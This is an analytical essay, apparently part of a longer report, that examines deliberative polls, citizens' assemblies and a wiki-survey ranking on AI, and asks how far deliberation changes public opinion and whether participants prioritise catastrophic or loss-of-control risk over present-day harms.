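Meta's forum of October 2023 is the most useful of these polls for studying how deliberation changes opinion, because *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports the control groups' answers alongside the participants'. The forum had 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and 1,108 people in control groups. The four national samples deliberated separately. The forum took place before companies were selling AI agents to the public, when chatbots were far weaker than they are now.

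The best-known result is that participants became more positive about AI. The table shows the percentage who thought AI had a positive impact.

| | Spain | United States | Germany | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 65.8% | 49.8% | 56.4% | 77.6% |
| After | 74.6% | 54.4% | 61.0% | 81.7% |
| Change in points | +8.8 | +4.6 | +4.6 | +4.1 |

All four increases are statistically significant, but most are small. The increase in the United States amounts to about 18 of the 393 participants. Chang and colleagues present these percentages without the control groups' answers to the same question, so readers can't subtract any effect of the news on opinion at the time.

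Between the two surveys, the share of participants who had ever used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot also rose, by 7 points in Germany and by 12 in both Brazil and the United States. Using chatbots may explain some of the participants' more favorable attitudes toward AI. In Stanford CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI*, Siu says that the shift was especially notable among people who had been unfamiliar with AI. This fits that explanation, but it fits learning from the discussions equally well. *Deliberation and AI Optimism*, by Arnesen, Tai and Serban, has since examined whether the increase differed between demographic groups.

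An AI-assisted platform ran the discussions, and a pleasant weekend with a software moderator could also make people think better of AI. A Finnish trial described by Gelauff and colleagues provides some evidence against a large effect of this kind. It randomly assigned people to meet in person with a human moderator, by video with a human moderator, or on the Stanford platform with no human moderator. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three conditions. The trial doesn't rule out a large effect in a poll about AI, because there the moderator is an example of the subject under discussion.

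#### What the control groups change

The report gives participants' and controls' ratings of the policy proposals, from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support). One proposal was that chatbots should be as humanlike as possible if the user knows they are talking to a chatbot. In Spain, the participants' average rose from 5.38 to 6.27, an increase of 0.896 before rounding, while the control group's rose from 5.35 to 5.55. The difference in differences is 0.896 − 0.20 = 0.696, so deliberation seems to account for about three-quarters of the participants' rise.

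The same proposal had quite different results elsewhere.

| Country | Change among participants | Change in the control group | Difference in differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | +0.90 | +0.20 | +0.70 |
| Germany | +0.05 | −0.25 | +0.30 |
| Brazil | +0.40 | +0.16 | +0.24 |
| United States | +0.10 | +0.40 | −0.30 |

Only the Spanish effect is statistically significant. The Brazilian participants' increase looked significant on its own, but it was too close to the control group's to count as an effect of deliberation. In the United States, attitudes toward humanlike chatbots improved more in the control group than among the people who deliberated.

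A German result shows that a before-and-after comparison can greatly overstate the effect of deliberation. German participants became more opposed to humanlike chatbots that don't tell users what they are. Their average score fell by 0.691 points, a highly significant change, but the average in the control group, which did not deliberate, fell by 0.502 over the same period, nearly three-quarters as much. The difference in differences is −0.691 − (−0.502) = −0.189, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

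Subtracting the control group's change can also exaggerate the effect of deliberation. Germany's largest difference in differences, 1.009, was on a proposal that chatbots should draw mainly on sources from the user's national organisations. Participants' support rose by only about 0.48. The rest of the effect comes from a fall of 0.53 in the control group, which had started out 0.7 points more favourable than the participants. German opinion may have been turning against national sources, and deliberation may have reversed that trend among participants. Alternatively, the control group's first average may have been high by chance and then fallen back.

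Across the whole forum, 30 of the 144 differences in differences (36 proposals in each of four countries) were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about seven at the 5% level. Deliberation clearly changed some opinions, but in most cases the participants' views moved no further than the control group's, or the difference was too small to rule out chance. Spain had eleven significant effects and the United States only four.

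The most consistent effects were about consent. After deliberation, support fell for letting chatbots use a person's past conversations without telling them. The difference in differences was −1.15 in Brazil, −0.60 in the United States and −0.49 in Spain (Germany's −0.46 was not significant). Support rose for the same practice if users knew about it and could see and delete their chat history, by 0.57 in Brazil, 0.51 in the United States and 0.99 in Spain. Participants were learning to distinguish acceptable uses of their data from unacceptable ones. The control group supports the claim that deliberation strengthened this conditional attitude, which people later also took to agents.

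#### What participants raised

None of the 36 proposals was about catastrophe or people losing the ability to stop an AI system. The closest were about whether chatbots should be predictable and stay within their intended use. Those proposals concerned jokes that might offend someone and customer-service bots that go off topic.

Participants did raise dangers that went beyond the proposals. Chang and colleagues report that participants highlighted lost jobs, privacy violations and the spread of misinformation, and wanted to tell technology companies that privacy and data security were paramount. The agenda was about how chatbots should behave, which has little to do with unemployment, so participants either brought that worry with them or arrived at it in discussion. The report's summary gives no sign that they did the same with extinction.

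This is only weak evidence that present-day harms come to mind more easily, because the briefing had participants thinking about ChatGPT as it was in 2023. It gave wrong answers to simple questions, which gave participants little reason to think AI was powerful.

### Algorithms in Norwegian public services

The largest increases in support for AI come from an older poll on a narrower subject. *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector* (Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues, 2024) reports a poll in which Norwegians deliberated on three ways the state could use AI: to decide where to settle refugees, which people on sick leave to invite to a meeting about returning to work, and which prisoners to parole. Fishkin and Siu co-wrote the paper. The events took place in June and September 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, with 118 participants and 89 controls.

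People in each group rated their support from 1 (oppose very strongly) to 7 (support very strongly), with 4 as neutral. The averages below come from the study's supplement, *Knowledge and Support for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2024), and the last column uses the unrounded figures.

| Use of AI | Participants before | Participants after | Controls before | Controls after | Difference in differences |
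|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settling refugees | 4.28 | 5.22 | 4.19 | 4.26 | +0.88 |
| Granting parole | 3.58 | 4.49 | 3.49 | 3.42 | +0.97 |
| Sick-leave meetings | 4.32 | 5.17 | 4.00 | 4.06 | +0.80 |

The control group hardly moved on any of the three, so taking part appears to have caused almost all of the change among participants. The researchers' own regressions gave effects between 0.85 and 1.0. A rise of 0.9 on this scale equals 1.5 points on a 0 to 10 scale, more than any effect in the chatbot forum. On parole, the participants' average moved from mild opposition to mild support.

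The change was probably this large partly because participants started with little knowledge of the subject. Few people have a settled opinion on how a welfare office should choose whom to invite to a meeting. Participants also said they knew more about AI and the existing procedures afterwards. The authors see the results as experimental support for earlier findings that people who know more about AI are more supportive of its use.

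That conclusion depends on what people learn. A day of discussion about parole teaches participants how inconsistently judges and officials decide now, and a well-designed algorithm may look good by comparison. A day of discussion about the prospects for controlling systems more capable than people could easily leave participants more worried. The Norwegian poll supports the view that information about particular public services makes people more comfortable with AI in those services. Its attitude questions covered only those three uses, and none were about catastrophe.

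### First-time voters in 2024 and 2026

In 2024 Stanford and several partners brought together 430 first-time American voters to discuss AI, energy, the economy, healthcare and democracy. Support for a federal role in preventing the sale or use of biased algorithms rose from 48.6% to 54.5%, a net change of about 25 people, according to Stanford FSI's *Historic America in One Room Deliberative Poll Releases Data on First-Time Voters'* (2024). The announcement compares the participants only with their own earlier answers, so it offers weaker evidence than the Norwegian study that deliberation had an effect.

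Over the same few days, support for a $15 federal minimum wage fell from 62% to 48%, and support for government-funded college tuition for those who couldn't afford it fell from 66% to 56%. Participants were not becoming keener on government action in general, so the rise suggests that something they heard about biased algorithms persuaded some of them.

The young voters were willing to let the government restrict companies' algorithms, but they were much less keen on rules for social media. Fast and Liu report in *Youth and Technology* that by the end, only 39% supported using AI to moderate harmful content. Support for requiring parental consent for users under 16 dropped from 55% to 39%, and proposals to block notifications to under-18s at night or during school hours ended with 12% support.

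Nathanael Fast, whose centre at the University of Southern California was one of the partners, said that the students strongly believed government should play a key role in "ensuring AI safety". The phrase probably had a broad meaning in this poll, since the AI results that the organisers published were about bias and content moderation and included no questions about catastrophe. People who worry about extinction often use it more narrowly, to mean keeping powerful systems under control.

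At a successor event in Washington on 8–11 July 2026, 400 first-time voters deliberated on AI again, this time alongside immigration, America's role in the world, democracy and elections (Hoover Institution, 2026). The Hoover account concentrates on how participants came to understand people they disagreed with. *NextGen Roundtable* (2026), by Close Up, the educational foundation that hosted the event, introduces an impact report on the participants' opinions and priorities. A poll that covers both AI and immigration is at least a promising place to ask how participants rank AI against other issues, because they have just spent days on problems that compete with it for the government's attention.

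### Warmer views of AI and the priority of catastrophe

These polls don't show that the public stops worrying about AI once it understands it, though a company that wants to build faster might cite them as proof. The statement "AI has a positive impact" is about AI's overall effect in the present. Someone may believe that AI already does a lot of good, and that it has a 95% chance of continuing to do so and a 5% chance of killing almost everyone. That person can agree with the statement and still consider preventing the catastrophe the most important political issue. Large majorities of Americans use AI, and large majorities worry that it could threaten human survival, so many must do both.

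Overall optimism about AI and concern about a particular danger can rise together. In the 2023 forum, the statement that gained the most agreement was that chatbots replicate the biases in their training data. Agreement rose by more than 11 points in both Spain and the United States, while the share of participants who saw AI's impact as positive also rose, by 8.8 and 4.6 points respectively. Participants in all four countries became less inclined to agree that chatbots would make students lose their ability to think critically. Predicting the change in concern about bias from the change in overall optimism would have given the wrong direction, and there is no reason to expect a better prediction for concern about extinction.

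Greater warmth towards AI could even raise the priority that participants give to catastrophic risk relative to other concerns. Suppose a participant rates their concern about misinformation from chatbots at 7 out of 10, and their concern about a catastrophe caused by future AI at 6. After a weekend of reassuring answers about chatbots, their concern about misinformation falls to 5, while nobody mentions catastrophe and that rating stays at 6. The participant now feels better about AI but ranks catastrophe above misinformation.

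Concern about catastrophe could also fall without participants hearing any argument about it. A good experience with a chatbot might make every danger from AI seem less real, including dangers that have nothing to do with chatbots. Participants might also conclude that companies that ask the public about consent will be careful about everything else. The existing results can't show which of these effects is larger.

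Stanford's lab could find out at little extra cost, since it already recruits the samples and control groups. It could add two questions to the surveys before and after its next forum on agents. The first would ask people to rate, from 0 to 10, how important it is to prevent a catastrophe caused by AI. The second would ask them to divide 100 points among four goals: preventing such a catastrophe, protecting jobs, protecting privacy, and protecting people who face biased algorithms. On the first question, the lab could detect a difference in differences of about half a point if the groups were as large as those in the American part of the 2023 forum. Both questions would be worth asking even in a forum that never discussed catastrophe, because any change would show how much opinions about everyday AI affect opinions about extinction.

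## What citizens' assemblies on AI have recommended

Members of a citizens' assembly write their own recommendations, unlike the participants in Stanford's polls. An assembly's final text is therefore a good place to check whether deliberation makes people want to prevent catastrophe above all else.

Evidence so far is limited. Assemblies and panels in Switzerland, the United States, the UK and Belgium have mostly recommended measures against present-day harms, along with oversight that could in principle also help address catastrophic risks. But their organisers asked very different questions, some of which gave participants almost no opportunity to discuss catastrophic risks.

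### From four uses of AI to AI in general

The US Public Assembly on High Risk Artificial Intelligence had the narrowest subject, with "high risk" meaning something like software that matches the wrong person's face. In October 2023, 40 randomly selected US residents from 21 states met by videoconference over eight days. Eight computer scientists and AI ethicists told them about regulation and about AI systems built on four kinds of data: search histories, health records, images of faces and administrative records (Zhang 2024, *Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI*). Brookings, the research institute that hosted the launch of the results, lists the members' tasks as assessing risks, working out who is responsible and identifying the harms these uses might cause.

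Members saw benefits as well as dangers in AI. They liked the idea of AI helping doctors with diagnosis, for example, but worried about wrong diagnoses and discrimination. They agreed that a system that violates people's human or civil rights does serious harm even when its output is technically correct. More of them held developers and deployers responsible for harm than held users responsible, and a majority wanted government agencies and courts, not developers, to decide who was accountable.

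In 2026, Snohomish County, just north of Seattle, asked its residents a similarly practical question: "How should your local government use AI?" (National Civic League, *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*). The county council had voted 3–1 in July 2025 to support an assembly, according to The Herald's *Help the county write rules for AI's robots* (2026). In August 2025, reporters revealed that city employees in the region were using ChatGPT for speeches, policy documents and replies to residents' emails.

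The organisers posted 15,000 letters and drew 40 people by lot from those who replied. Barrett and Greene's *A New Way to Hear from the Public* reports that 32 came on the first day and 29 worked on the final recommendations. This is why some accounts of the assembly give 40 members and others 29. Members received $500 for three weekends of work. They heard from technology and law professors, AI company leaders and a visiting former prime minister of Norway. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) reports that they also acted out scenes, including one in which a caller tries to report a heart attack to an obtuse AI operator.

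Each recommendation needed 80% support in an anonymous vote, and 35 of more than 50 passed. The only unanimous one was that the county should use AI only where it is the best solution to the problem. Members also wanted staff to disclose when they use AI to answer an email, humans to make all final decisions, and residents to have legal recourse if their data leaks. A new board of technical experts, residents and county employees would provide human oversight after the assembly ended.

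A recommendation that AI should not replace an entire department or type of job failed with 79% of the vote. If all 29 members voted, 23 supported it, and one more vote would have been enough. Someone who looked only at the 35 recommendations that passed would underestimate how many members wanted to protect jobs.

The assembly in French-speaking Switzerland had a much wider subject, AI and its effects on society. EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, organised it with the University of Geneva over two weekends in November 2025. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the organisers wrote to 7,000 random addresses, 734 people answered a questionnaire about AI, and 177 of those said they could spare four days. A weighted lottery then picked 40 of the volunteers.

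The volunteers were more likely than other respondents to have a degree (49% against 44%) and less likely to be on the political right (7% against 11%). Of the final 40 chosen by lottery, 37.5% had degrees, below the share among the other respondents, and 8% were on the right.

Marcel Salathé, co-director of the EPFL AI Center, introduced members to the history of AI, how it works, the data and energy it needs, open models and Swiss initiatives. Two members of the national parliament discussed digital sovereignty, governance, data security and regulation. Members then chose their own issues, which they had grouped into eight clusters by the end of the first weekend. They cut the eight to five by merging some and dropping one as a separate theme.

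A citizens' panel in Belgium also considered AI broadly, during the country's presidency of the EU Council in 2024. The presidency's report on the panel, *Une vision citoyenne sur l’intelligence artificielle au sein de l’Union européenne*, contains nine key messages. They include helping people at work without replacing them, rethinking economic power, making the most of AI in research, limiting its environmental footprint and dealing with deepfakes. Another message, which calls for investment in current and future generations, probably concerns education more than survival, because its title is about learning to live with AI.

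The UK's People's Panel on AI, whose members came from across England, met in the week of the November 2023 AI Safety Summit, where governments discussed the dangers of the most advanced models. On one day, the members attended sessions on the future of work and then watched a recording of the summit's closing plenary (Connected by Data, *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 4*, 2023). Their first recommendation was a global governing body for AI (Davies, *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*, 2023).

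### Sorting the Swiss proposals

The Swiss assembly is the best one for counting proposals, because its final report lists them all. The organisers give the total as 20, which would be two proposals for society and two for policymakers on each of five issues. The report lists 19, because the last issue has only one proposal for society.

The sorting rule here goes by each proposal's wording and ignores its authors' motives, which are hard to know.

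- **Catastrophe:** the proposal mentions mass death or loss of control over AI, or would make little sense without such a danger. A limit on how capable a model may be would count.
- **Present-day harms:** the proposal deals with a harm that AI already causes, such as lost jobs, scams, dependence on chatbots or the copying of artists' work.
- **General oversight:** the proposal creates a power or a check that a government could use both against present-day harms and against catastrophe, such as a regulator, an audit or a liability rule.
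- **Neither:** everything else.

A proposal that fits two categories goes in the more specific one, so a task force on cybercrime counts as a measure against a present-day harm, though it is also a kind of oversight.

| Issue | Present-day harms | General oversight | Catastrophe | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role of the state | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Access and education | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| World of work | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
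| Traceability | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Responsible practices | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **14** | **3** | **0** | **2** |

The 14 proposals on present-day harms include a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, a label for work made by humans, and more money for sports clubs, scouts and theatres so that people keep meeting in person. The three on general oversight would create a federal AI office, set up an independent body to audit ethical compliance, and have politicians, experts and citizens work together to check that officials carry out the national strategy. The two in the last column would support AI research.

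Some of these classifications are debatable. Research money could pay for work on keeping AI under control, and a cybercrime task force might stop an attack on a power grid that would have killed thousands. Moving all three proposals to general oversight would change the totals to 13 and 6, but it is hard to think of a reasonable rule that would put any proposal in the catastrophe column.

The totals make members' priorities look more lopsided than they were. Each issue had room for four proposals, so choosing work, education and traceability almost guaranteed 12 proposals on present-day harms. If members had made catastrophe one of their five issues, there would probably be about four proposals on it, even if most members considered it the least important of the five.

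The other assemblies seem to have leaned more toward general oversight. In Snohomish, more than 95% of members wanted the county to audit AI systems according to their risk and to have an employee check any algorithmic decision against a resident. The US assembly's views on accountability and the global body recommended by the UK panel also concern general oversight. The recommendations on email disclosure, data leaks and deepfakes are about present-day harms.

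### How much general oversight would help against catastrophe

General oversight could serve both aims, but a measure that works well against biased software may do very little about a catastrophe.

The US assembly wanted developers and deployers to be liable for harm, which gives a hospital software company, for example, a good reason to test its product. Liability is much weaker against very large harms because a company can't pay out more than it has, and after an extinction nobody would be left to sue. If a company worth $100 billion takes a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $100 billion, but the company can expect to pay at most 1% of its value, or $1 billion, which is a hundredth of the expected damage.

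Audits have a similar weakness, because they can miss rare disasters. One group in Snohomish proposed that the county stop using any system with an error rate above 15%, while others preferred 5%. Either limit makes sense for software that sorts permit applications. But if a system fails disastrously once in a million decisions, an audit of 1,000 decisions has about a 0.1% chance of including a failure. Preventing catastrophe requires audits that look for dangerous abilities, which an error rate doesn't measure.

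Assembly members in Snohomish County recommended human control, with a person making every final decision, and they had in mind decisions by county staff about county residents. This is probably the recommendation that campaigners on extinction risk from AI would most like to quote. It would protect someone whom an algorithm wrongly refuses a benefit, but it would not apply to an AI company's model that copies itself to another server, because county employees have no say over that.

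Jurisdiction limits the other measures too. The proposed oversight board in Snohomish could stop the county from using a dangerous product but couldn't stop anyone from building it. A Swiss federal office could do more, at least for products sold in Switzerland. The global body in the UK panel's first recommendation could in theory set rules for every company that trains advanced models, so that recommendation may be the most useful against catastrophe. Its value would depend on whether the body could inspect those companies, and the proposed global assembly on frontier AI would face the same problem.

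### The Swiss survey and the Swiss proposals

The 734 people who answered the Swiss questionnaire were quite worried about losing control of AI. They rated their concern about six problems separately, which measures absolute concern. They also picked up to two priorities for Swiss AI policy, which is closer to measuring relative priority. The table lists three of their concerns next to the assembly's proposals. The percentages who chose privacy and uncontrolled AI come from the EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master*. The percentage for jobs is an estimate, because the final report gives it only as 9.1% of all answers, and respondents gave nearly two answers each.

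| Problem | Very or extremely concerned | Chose it as a policy priority | Assembly proposals about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy and personal data | 65% | 68% | 1 |
| Uncontrolled AI | 63% | 40% | 0 |
| Lost jobs | 59% | about 17% | 4 |

Almost the same share of Swiss respondents worried about uncontrolled AI as about lost jobs. But when they could pick only two priorities, more than twice as many chose preventing uncontrolled AI as chose preventing unemployment and supporting workers. In the American message test, by contrast, jobs scored highest and existential risk lowest. However, the full Swiss option was "uncontrolled or dangerous AI", which is much broader than extinction, so a respondent thinking of a faulty self-driving car could have chosen it.

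Four of the assembly's proposals concern work, and none concerns uncontrolled AI. This apparent reversal doesn't show that four days of deliberation shifted people's concern from catastrophe to jobs, because the comparison isn't a before-and-after test.

The proposals come from 40 of the 734 people surveyed. The organisers could work out from the questionnaires what those 40 thought at the start, but the published percentages cover all 734. If the 40 were typical, about 16 of them had chosen uncontrolled AI as a priority, though the real number could easily have been 11 or 21.

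The tasks also differed, because respondents ticked boxes on a prewritten list, while assembly members had to come up with issues, defend them in a group and turn them into concrete proposals. That is much easier to do for retraining than for uncontrolled AI. Sixteen members could have kept the priorities they arrived with and still failed to get a proposal into the final text.

The number of proposals on any subject is a poor measure of its priority. Privacy was by far the most popular priority in the survey, yet only one proposal and the title of the fifth issue mention data protection. This is not good evidence that deliberation made the Swiss stop caring about their personal data.

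Thirty-nine members completed the organisers' exit questionnaire. On average, they reported a more favourable view of AI than before. The change was statistically significant, but there was no control group. Attitudes also became more favourable in Stanford's chatbot forum, and both results are equally weak evidence about concern over losing control of AI.

Up to 137 people who had volunteered for the same four days but weren't drawn in the lottery could have served as a control group. They differed from the 40 who were drawn mainly by chance and by the lottery's weights, which researchers could adjust for. They would have been a better comparison group than most deliberative polls have, because they were just as willing to give up two weekends. The organisers could have asked both groups to choose their two priorities again at the end of November. With groups of 40 and 137, the margin of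 error on the difference would be about 17 percentage points, so the comparison would have detected a fall in support for preventing uncontrolled AI from 40% to 20%, but probably not a fall to 30%.

### Did members dismiss catastrophe, or did nobody ask?

The question put to the US assembly is enough to explain why it said nothing about extinction. Members spent eight days on four uses of AI, and anyone with strong views about extinction would have had to change the subject from topics such as health records to express them.

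In Snohomish, some members did try to change the subject. The assembly's organiser, Jillian Youngblood, had told The Herald beforehand that members would "start with a blank page", but the county had set them a question. Jessica Rhodes, who works in an elementary school, complained that facilitators kept steering the group away from the environmental effects of data centres. According to *Citizens work together to come up with their county's AI policies* (Sanford, 2026), Youngblood called the county's question the "remit" and said the organisers wanted to stay focused on it.

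Rhodes and a few others wrote a list of environmental recommendations on their own time, and after some back-and-forth the facilitators agreed to put it in an appendix to the final report. A few members who cared enough could therefore get a concern from outside the remit into the report, but there is no sign that anyone tried to do this for extinction.

That is some evidence of what mattered to these members, but the programme had already drawn their attention to the environment. The organisers had listed environmental considerations among the topics for discussion with experts. One of the scenes that members acted out was a public meeting about data centres, and none was about a machine takeover.

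The reasons that AI's fiercest critics gave are perhaps better evidence. Hillary Moralez arrived hoping the assembly could "basically just stop everything", which many people who fear extinction also want, but she talked about labour, rights and dignity. Rhodes, who was "very against AI", talked about the environment and about the country moving too fast. Both had good reason to raise extinction, the most frightening argument available, but neither did in the interviews that KNKX and Sanford published.

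Members' questions to the experts were of the same kind. Al Hleileh, who runs the procurement company Civic Marketplace, recalls them asking whether AI could be wrong in a particular case, what happens to their data when someone buys the vendor, and who answers for a decision about a permit or a benefit. His recollection appears in Barrett and Greene's article, which his company supported. It is still believable, because people who had just learned that their county already used AI to assist 911 operators would probably ask such questions.

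The Swiss assembly's silence on uncontrolled AI is harder to explain away, because members could choose any issue to do with AI and had all already seen uncontrolled AI on the questionnaire. One theme did drop out between the first weekend and the final list, but the final report doesn't name it.

The briefing may have influenced the recommendations more than the question did. Members asked for lasting funding for AI research and named EPFL, which was hosting them, and Apertus, an open Swiss model that EPFL helped to build. Few people would think of Apertus unprompted, and Salathé's introduction had covered open models and Swiss initiatives. Members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, and universities were already the institutions that survey respondents trusted most, so there is no need to suspect bad faith. The published outline of the presentations doesn't mention how AI might escape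 human control. If a presentation on Swiss models can lead to a proposal to fund one, an hour on that subject could well have led to a proposal about it.

The Swiss preamble comes closest to an unprompted mention of catastrophic risk. The organisers compiled it under the motto "AI, good servant, bad master" from spontaneous remarks members made at the end. Members called for limits on AI systems' capacity to make decisions autonomously, and for a relationship of control rather than dependence. They also thought AI might be developing too fast for politics to keep up.

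Members were objecting to AI making decisions in their place. In the rest of the preamble, they urge people to keep human friends and ask for a choice about whether to use AI at all, so they seem to have been picturing a person who lets a chatbot run their life. A researcher who worries about loss of control could agree with their whole demand, but under the sorting rule it counts as general oversight. It also never became a proposal, so no office or law would put it into effect.

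Silence is stronger evidence that members don't care when they would have been likely to speak up if they did. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that an assembly's members consider catastrophe a top priority.

- In an assembly on AI in general, members who consider it a top priority might leave it out of their recommendations 40% of the time, and other members 95% of the time. After silence, the chance that it was a top priority falls to 0.40 ÷ (0.40 + 0.95), or about 30%.
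- In an assembly on a county's software, the figures might be 90% and 99%. After silence, the chance is 0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.99), or about 48%.

The percentages are invented, but the contrast is realistic. The Swiss result should lower estimates of how much the Swiss members prioritised catastrophe, though not to zero. The US and Snohomish results should barely change estimates for their members. Organisers can avoid the problem by asking people about AI's risks directly, as the Collective Intelligence Project did with OpenAI in *AI Risk Prioritization*.

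What members hear also seems to affect the scope of their recommendations. The UK panel, whose members had followed an international summit on advanced AI, asked for a global body. The Swiss, who had met two members of their national parliament, asked for a federal office. The residents of Snohomish, who had reviewed a list of the AI tools their county already used, asked for a county board. The organisers' questions explain much of this pattern, since a county assembly is usually asked about what a county can do. But the pattern also suggests that an assembly is more likely to recommend something capable of preventing a catastrophe if its members hear from people who work on risks of that scale.

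## Public exercises that ranked AI risks

A ranking exercise makes participants decide how much each risk matters, whereas a citizens' assembly can leave a risk out of its recommendations without deciding this. The Collective Intelligence Project, an American non-profit organisation that gathers public input for AI companies and governments, ran a ranking exercise in June 2023, and OpenAI agreed to consider and respond to the results. Over two weeks, 1,000 Americans compared pairs of statements about making AI safe and could add their own. ChatGPT had been released little more than six months earlier, so the results reflect an early stage of public opinion on AI.

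### How a wiki survey turns votes into a score

The Project used All Our Ideas, a free website for running wiki surveys. In *Wiki Surveys*, Salganik and Levy (2015) took the name from Wikipedia because respondents help write the survey. The organisers supply some "seed" statements. The site shows each respondent a series of paired statements, and the respondent picks one from each pair. Anyone can submit a new statement for later respondents to vote on. When New York City used the site for its sustainability plan, 1,436 respondents added 464 ideas to the original 25, according to *Wiki surveys* (2012), an earlier version of the paper.

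Suppose a survey has three statements, about preventing scams, job losses and an AI takeover, and each pair gets ten votes. The statement about scams beats the one about jobs 6–4 and the one about takeover 7–3, and the other two tie 5–5.

- Scams wins 6 + 7 = 13 of its 20 contests, a score of 65.
- Jobs wins 4 + 5 = 9 of 20, a score of 45.
- Takeover wins 3 + 5 = 8 of 20, a score of 40.

The Project describes its "Priority Score" as a ratio of wins to losses, but the published scores run from 20 to 67 and make sense only as something like the percentage of contests won. If they were ratios, even the least popular statement would have won 20 times as often as it lost.

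Every win for one statement is a loss for another, so the scores average 50 if all the statements appear equally often. The scores therefore measure relative priority, not absolute concern. Voters who were very worried about all three dangers could produce the same scores as voters who were only slightly worried about them.

A high score also requires broad appeal. If 40% of voters would rank the takeover statement first and the other 60% would rank it last, it scores 40. A statement that everyone finds slightly better than average will easily score higher.

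### The statements at the top and bottom

The sample in the 2023 exercise matched the US population by age, gender, income and region. Each statement completed a sentence about making AI safe for the public that began "I want to make sure…". The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) reports a final pool of 136 statements, 92 from the organisers and 44 from participants. The table gives the five highest-ranked and five lowest-ranked statements in shortened form.

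| Statement | Priority Score |
|---|---|
| People fully understand AI and don't over-rely on something they don't understand | 67 |
| There is enough regulation to make AI good for society | 66 |
| AI has controls for checking facts and detecting hate speech and planned violence | 64 |
| AI helps people and doesn't hurt them | 64 |
| Nobody uses AI for subversive purposes, and its developers are transparent | 63 |
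| People don't get too attached to chatbots as partners or friends | 37 |
| The model just repeats what its user will agree with | 37 |
| AI models are dangerous and need regulation like that for nuclear weapons | 35 |
| AI models are free to speak as they wish, like people | 33 |
| Developers drop regulations and disclaimers and let AI run wild | 20 |

Participants wrote all five of the top-ranked statements, which is a good reason to let them add their own. The organisers had designed their seed statements around possible tests of language models, but participants cared more about rules and public understanding.

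Sampling error could change the order of the top five statements. If these Americans voted as often as the New Yorkers, who gave about 22 responses each, each statement appeared in roughly 320 contests. The margin of error on a score would then be about 5 points, and wider for statements that participants added late. An error of that size would be far too small to explain the gap between 67 and 35.

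The wording of the statements also affects how the votes can be interpreted. The winning statement makes two points, and some people may have supported it for the point about public understanding without giving much thought to overreliance. The statement about repeating what users agree with seems to lack a "not", so the voters who rejected it may have disliked flattery.

### Where catastrophe ranked

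The Project also sorted the statements into 15 categories and ordered them by average score. Some statements apparently belong to more than one category, since the counts add up to more than 136.

| Place | Category | What it covers | Statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Oversight | Human monitoring and control of AI | 5 |
| 2 | Understanding | Public knowledge of AI, reasons for its outputs | 5 |
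| 3 | Governance | Regulation, transparency, company accountability | 32 |
| 4 | Misuse | Scams, hacking, disinformation, weapons | 19 |
| 5 | Performance and truthfulness | Accuracy and reliability | 12 |
| 6 | Advanced AI | AI "taking over" or developing survival instincts | 10 |
| 7 | Ecosystem | Monopolies, arms races, open source | 6 |
| 8 | Diversity and inclusion | Unequal treatment of different groups | 14 |
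| 9 | Social and economic | Jobs, inequality, democracy, environment | 21 |
| 10 | Legality | Copyright, false claims by sellers | 5 |
| 11 | Ethics and behaviour | Privacy, child safety, toxic content | 18 |
| 12 | Cognitive impact | Critical thinking, literacy, creativity | 3 |
| 13 | Wellbeing | Mental and social health | 4 |
| 14 | Accessibility | Who can use AI and whom it affects | 9 |
| 15 | Non-interference | Fear of heavy-handed rules | 3 |

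The top three categories are about how to manage risks. The Collective Intelligence Project concluded that people care more about good governance than about any specific risk. That may be right, but this format favors governance statements. Hardly anyone opposes "sufficient" regulation, because each voter can decide what is sufficient.

Misuse came first among the eleven categories that describe types of risk. Advanced AI came third, ahead of the categories that include biased treatment, lost jobs and privacy. This is a surprisingly strong result for catastrophic risk. In the message test by Trippenbach and colleagues, which also made people choose, existential risk came last and jobs came first. The two questions differed, since one was about what would make AI safe and the other was about which message was most compelling. A person can consider AI takeover a serious safety problem and still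 find a message about their own job more compelling. The category ranking also grouped jobs with inequality and the environment, so it doesn't show how the statements about jobs did on their own.

Sixth place may understate concern about catastrophe. The misuse category grouped biological weapons with scams and misinformation, and voters who feared an AI takeover would have had good reason to support the oversight statements, which ranked highest. But many people who only wanted a human to check a chatbot's work would have supported those statements too.

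As evidence in the other direction, the statement comparing AI to nuclear weapons placed 134th out of 136, while a general call for regulation placed second. Many participants evidently wanted rules for AI but did not accept that it was as dangerous as a nuclear weapon, or at least did not like the comparison. The statement also fit poorly with the sentence it was supposed to complete. No statement about takeover reached the top five.

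The organisers removed statements they could not act on, so these were never ranked. Their example is that humankind "should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL", which someone who expects AI to kill everyone might write. The exercise could therefore measure how people ranked ways of making AI safer, but not how many would have preferred to stop building it.

### From the ranking to OpenAI

The Project made six recommendations to companies: monitor what models do after release, test for overreliance, show that they enforce their usage policies, share data on how people use AI, explain the technology better, and create more forums for public input. None concerned takeover, though in its appendix the Project suggested testing models for power-seeking behaviour. Overreliance got a recommendation because it was in the winning statement, even though the category on mental skills ranked twelfth. Whoever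 writes the recommendations can change the priorities a good deal by choosing whether to follow individual statements or categories.

Six participants then discussed the results with OpenAI at a roundtable. The organisers had recruited them from the first few volunteers, so they were probably more interested in AI than most. One said people had stopped memorising routes because of GPS and might stop thinking for themselves because of AI, and admitted already "falling into that same trap". Another feared that AI would become better than people at every decision, governments would come to rely on it, and people would "lose control" over their lives.

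That second fear is the clearest mention any participant made of loss of control. In it, people gradually give up control because the AI's decisions are better, and no machine rebels. A safety researcher might regard this as a route to catastrophe, but the participant described a loss of freedom and did not mention mass death.

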